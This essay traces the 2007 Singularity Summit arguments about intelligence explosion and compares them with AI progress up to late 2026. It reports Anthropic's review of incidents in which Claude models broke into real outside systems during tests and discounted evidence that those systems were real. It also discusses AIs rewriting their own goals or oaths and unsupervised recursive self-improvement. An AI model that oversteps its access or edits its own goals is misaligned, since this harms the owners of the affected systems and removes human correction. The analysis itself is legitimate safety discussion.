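J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing agreed that fixed moral rules were a poor solution. According to Bailey, he asked how well the Code of Hammurabi would have dealt with the Enron fraud, and added that a very smart AI could rewrite any rules in its source code. He wanted AI developers to cultivate a conscience instead, because people use conscience to extend moral rules to unforeseen situations. He also wanted them to publish the source code so that others could inspect it.

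A conscience handles new cases better than a list of rules. But an AI that can rewrite its rules can also rewrite its conscience, so Hall still needed to explain why it wouldn't want to. Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi could provide that explanation. Hall's proposal also doesn't fully solve the problem of the Greeks, since many of them had a conscience and kept slaves. To do better than they did, the AI would need a conscience that improves over time.

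In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, James Hughes (2007) doubted that an AI's goals would stay the same, because motivations "can drift" and "can be edited". He illustrated this with a cartoon robot that swears on Wikipedia's definition of honour not to kill anyone, then leaves to edit the definition. Gandhi's reasoning would stop the robot only if it cared about honour as the entry defined it when it swore. If it cared only about obeying whatever the entry said, it could easily escape its oath by editing the entry. So the argument that goals survive depends on the designers stating them properly in the first place.

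Hughes called the Friendly AI project good, but thought it was magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory to solve the world's problems. He preferred international agreements, monitoring of computer networks for dangerous software, and improvements to human intelligence so that people could keep up. He expected believers in the Singularity to object that an AI would reach godhood in 3.5 seconds. If they were right, he replied, people should discuss how to prevent that. His measures, like the regulation Hibbard wanted, would have to be in place before a sudden takeoff.

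### Steady growth and gradual change

Peter Norvig of Google questioned whether progress was accelerating. According to Bailey, Norvig said that global GDP had grown by a fairly steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. The 1.6% appears to be growth per person, since total output grew by closer to 3% a year.

Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that GDP misses improvements in quality. Bailey illustrates the point about quality by comparing an Apple II, which cost about $7,800 in 2007 money, with a far more capable iMac at $1,149. This is a fair defence of Kurzweil's forecasts about computers, but in making it he gives up much of the broader claim that technological change in general is speeding up.

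Norvig's figures weaken Good's argument less. Unmodified human brains produced all of that century's growth, and Good's loop starts only when technology improves the minds that do the inventing. But the world had far more scientists at the end of the century than at the beginning, and growth per person stayed about the same. That suggests new ideas may get harder to find, which would also tend to lower *k* in a self-improving AI.

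Brooks, whose talk was titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", accepted that general AI would come but questioned how suddenly. In IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Anne Corwin took him to mean that the Singularity would be gradual. Orban recorded that Brooks compared his audience to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloon in 1783 and weren't asking the right questions about the airline industry.

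One of Brooks's examples shows how far gradual progress can go without any robot redesigning itself. Stanford's robot vehicles took about six hours to travel a few metres in 1979, and in 2005 they covered 200 kilometres in the same time. Orban's notes give the earlier distance as 2 metres, while histories of robotics usually give 20. Even from 20 metres, the distance increased 10,000-fold in 26 years.

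Brooks also expected people to change along with their machines. "We and our world won't be us anymore," he told the audience, according to a news report copied on the blog *I think I saw this movie* (2007). If so, the human level that AI might surpass would be changing too.

How much Brooks and Yudkowsky disagreed depends on how long the period would last. Yudkowsky later wrote, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. If Brooks meant several decades, they would have a real disagreement, since people could then correct an AI's goals along the way.

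### Kurzweil, the press and later use

The conference ended with a dialogue with Kurzweil. MIRI's archive page and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* both list Yudkowsky, Christine Peterson and Hughes as the other participants, though the Hebrew blog's list from that month names only Kurzweil. Bailey doesn't report what Yudkowsky said in it, but other statements from that month show that he and Kurzweil disagreed about when AI would arrive. Kurzweil told the Summit that AI would exist before 2030. In his radio interview, Yudkowsky had doubted forecasts of powerful AI for 2020 to 2030, because people didn't yet understand the mind well enough to build one.

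The second Summit drew more press than the first. Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, counted about 1,000 people, including representatives of more than 40 media outlets. That attendance figure matches the ticket income better than Bailey's 600. A discussion on the technology news site Slashdot, *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007), opened with Good's 1965 passage and drew 543 comments. Bailey ended by hoping that the Institute would create a friendly AI first, since he doubted that anyone could permanently stop dangerous people from building AI in secret.

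Yudkowsky's distinctions didn't settle what "Singularity" meant. *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), an attendee's account, concluded that there was no agreed definition of a singularity and no consensus on whether one would happen. A year later, Wood was still presenting Good, Vinge and Kurzweil as contributors to a single idea. The science writer John Horgan mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil in 2008, as he admits in the introduction to the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

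People closer to Yudkowsky adopted the division. The *FAI FAQ draft*, written for a guide to Friendly AI, answers "What is the Singularity?" with his three meanings and cites his 2007 essay. It lists the intelligence explosion first, though Yudkowsky had listed it last.

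## How the claims compare with AI development since

Yudkowsky gave no date or growth rate in either talk, so only the pattern of progress he described can be compared with AI development since 2007. He claimed that AI would quickly cross the range of human intelligence, that it would jump in ability by improving itself, and that people had to settle its goals beforehand.

### Crossing the human range

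If the range of human ability is narrow, AI should get from weak to the best human performance much faster than it got to the weak level. Chess is a good test because people and programs can be rated on the same scale. The opposite happened there. Programs first played complete games in the late 1950s and reached the standard of an ordinary amateur about ten years later. They needed another thirty years to beat the world champion, which Deep Blue did in 1997.

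Yudkowsky could reply that chess is a single skill, while his line measured general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, is closer to what he had in mind. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra reached 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so scores also depend a good deal on the software around a model.

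Eight months is a very short time, but the score measures how much of the test a model can do, not where the model falls between the least able adult and Einstein. So ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that models can quickly go from failure to competence at one kind of task, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

In his 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky thought AI was moving at a "slow but steady pace" along a general scale from a rock through bacteria, lizards and mice to humans, and he wrote as if it had yet to reach the mouse. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as gw (2026) mentions in passing in *gw's Shortform*. If his 2013 placement and this result belong on the same scale, AI covered most of it in 13 years.

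Human and machine intelligence may not fit on a single scale. Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that machines have been overtaking people one field at a time for decades. If so, a machine of "roughly human-level" ability would be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. On this view, AI does not enter or leave the human range at any single moment, so no single measurement can show how long it takes to cross it.

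### AI that helps to build AI

The claim that AI would improve AI has held up best. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when the company's Claude models started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster once they could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

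METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

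A doubled pace would require a much larger increase in the speed of the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training, and AI assistance speeds up only the software. If software supplies half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
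2. Better software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration. Cotra allows for an acceleration of two to three times, which means four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour accounted for two-thirds of software progress instead of half, a 2.5-fold acceleration would need about four times the labour, not six. Even if people are working ten times as fast, they have only doubled the rate of progress, because their experiments still need chips.

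The doubling may also have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. The likely cause then was reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and might be the same gain a year later, in which case AI-written code contributed less to it than METR believes.

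Whatever its size, the current loop differs from the one in Yudkowsky's 2006 abstract, in which an AI edits its own source code. A language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to make a model generally smarter by editing those numbers directly. Instead, Claude writes software and helps with experiments under staff direction, and Anthropic then trains a new model. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, according to gw.

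AI progress depends on training data as well as code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. In these experiments, a program that rewrote only its own model code would have missed the larger source of improvement. The balance may be different at the largest companies, whose models are vastly bigger.

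### Faster progress without a jump

A discontinuous gain would show up as a new model far above the trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. Eight models set records in that period, and each beat the previous record by less than three points. Epoch estimates the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

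Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The earlier pace of fourteen points a year, continued from March, would have led to about 168, so Fable was roughly five months ahead of that pace. This is a noticeable acceleration, but much smaller than the one Yudkowsky's chain reaction would eventually produce.

The index had sped up once before, in 2024. Epoch AI found that this acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and appeared in three of the four measures it examined. Human researchers developed those models, so a faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is driving its own improvement.

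OpenAI's figures look more dramatic. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before it is trained to be an assistant, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, judging that shared safety standards were more urgent than keeping the numbers from competitors. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the 13 models in that record to calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it previously did in a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

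Some of this may come from a backlog of research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In gw's view, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test data are limited.

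Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend but the capability indexes didn't. To explain the gap between loss and capability, METR researchers have hypothesised that models differ in how well they use a longer output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

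The closest thing to a jump may be Anthropic's Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the pattern looks like a general acceleration. People outside the companies could therefore mistake an acceleration for a single jump.

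### Why a doubled pace doesn't prove that *k* is above 1

At a *k* of 0.5, each improvement by human researchers leads to two in all, counting the original, so progress runs at twice its old speed for as long as people keep supplying new ideas. We'd therefore expect a doubled pace from a chain like this one, which dies out without human help.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes the same behaviour in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time they pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value. The level kept climbing only once *k* passed 1. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. No AI company has tested this, since they all keep adding researchers and chips.

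Fermi's reactor also shows how much delay matters. At a *k* of 1.0006, its neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Training runs and chip factories slow AI's feedback in a similar way. Yudkowsky's fast scenario needs an AI that can use its gains to improve itself further almost at once, by rewriting its software or taking over existing hardware.

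Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses a threshold that companies could measure. It is based on the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does all the research, feedback outweighs diminishing returns if this ratio is above 1, and progress fizzles out if it is below 1.

Simple estimates of the ratio are too high because some methods work better in larger training runs, and computing power would hardly grow during an explosion driven by software alone. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a year of software progress raises efficiency by a factor of 3.3 when measured at the new, larger scale, but only 2.5 at the old one. If research inputs had tripled that year, the ratio would be 1.10 before the correction and 0.83 after it, on opposite sides of the threshold.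 Davidson expects the real correction to be small and asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle its size.

### Hanson's case for gradual, shared progress

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the idea of a sudden, local explosion in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but Hanson argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

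Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this. The team showed working hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson didn't think a few more key insights would have saved it, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. And when information leaks easily, competitors copy the leader, so the gaps between them stay small.

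Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors but added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software did not change the team members' brains.

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky described the kind of project he expected, in which a small team gains some deep insights, works in a basement for a while and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing, and he didn't think more computing power alone would solve the problem.

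In the 2013 paper he gave a fuller argument that improvement wouldn't run out quickly. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra intelligence had brought sharply diminishing returns, our ancestors' brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, since a smaller brain could have done the same work for less energy. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection kept getting good returns without foresight and under fairly steady pressure, so he argued that an AI applying its own growing intelligence to the task should do much better. This is reasonable evidence against the view that brains stop improving much just above the chimpanzee's level. It is much weaker evidence about software, where the easy improvements might be gone after a few years.

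Yudkowsky also addressed Hanson's point about leaks. Knowledge crosses borders, which is why the most advanced country doesn't race away from the others. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes, so they fell further and further behind. He expected an AI project to be more like the early humans, so that even a seven-day lead might grow into total dominance. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing improvements. He said that this and Hanson's argument had moved him some way towards expecting a shared outcome.

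So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. The Epoch record passed from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and back between March and December 2025, and Anthropic held it in November 2026. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, OpenAI's most important lead of the period lasted about a year and didn't grow. AI development has also needed enormous computing power, and fewer deep insights than Yudkowsky expected. Pachocki writes that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, a simple process whose results are hard to interpret.

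Some evidence also supports Yudkowsky. Engelbart's tools never seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, whereas METR found that AI had probably done this at Anthropic. Companies also guard what they learn. Anthropic, for example, told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. A lead based on such secrets could last longer than Hanson expected, especially if each model helps build the next.

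The 2013 paper also predicted that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into a fast intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. Today's systems make steady progress with a great deal of outside help, so they haven't tested this prediction. Yudkowsky put the chance that any particular advance would set off an explosion well below 50%, but he thought it much more likely that some advance would do so over the coming decades.

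### Tyler's case that the explosion has already begun

Tim Tyler agrees with Yudkowsky that intelligence grows through a chain reaction, but thinks the reaction started millions of years ago. His evidence includes the growth of the largest brains since the Cambrian period and, more recently, networks that link people with machines. Nobody could design a modern processor without a computer, and programs already compile, test and help write other programs. Tyler therefore expects machine parts to replace the human parts of this partnership gradually.

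This describes the work at Anthropic in 2026 quite well, where Claude writes much of the code and engineers review it. But that does little to settle the argument about speed. Tyler defines an explosion as exponential growth, which can be very slow. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives the example of productivity in developed countries, which by one estimate grew at about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century. A process that has run slowly for millions of years could still speed up sharply when machines take over the last human part of the loop.

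### Goals and later correction

The need to settle an AI's goals in advance depends on whether people could still correct them later. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

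The incidents support Yudkowsky's warning that an AI may not have the goals its makers intended. They don't show that the goals had to be right from the start, because Anthropic could study the failures and train later models differently. That depends on people staying in control of the process. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that uncertainty about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, is a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. One of the companies closest to building such a system therefore now accepts a good part of Yudkowsky's concern.

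### How the forecasts looked in late 2026

In a response to OpenAI's loss chart, quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky had not predicted this either, though he had never tried to forecast in such detail.

Several close observers had expected slower progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had thought too fast.

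Cotra and nostalgebraist disagree about what happens next. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic's models should instead keep improving at roughly their present pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024.
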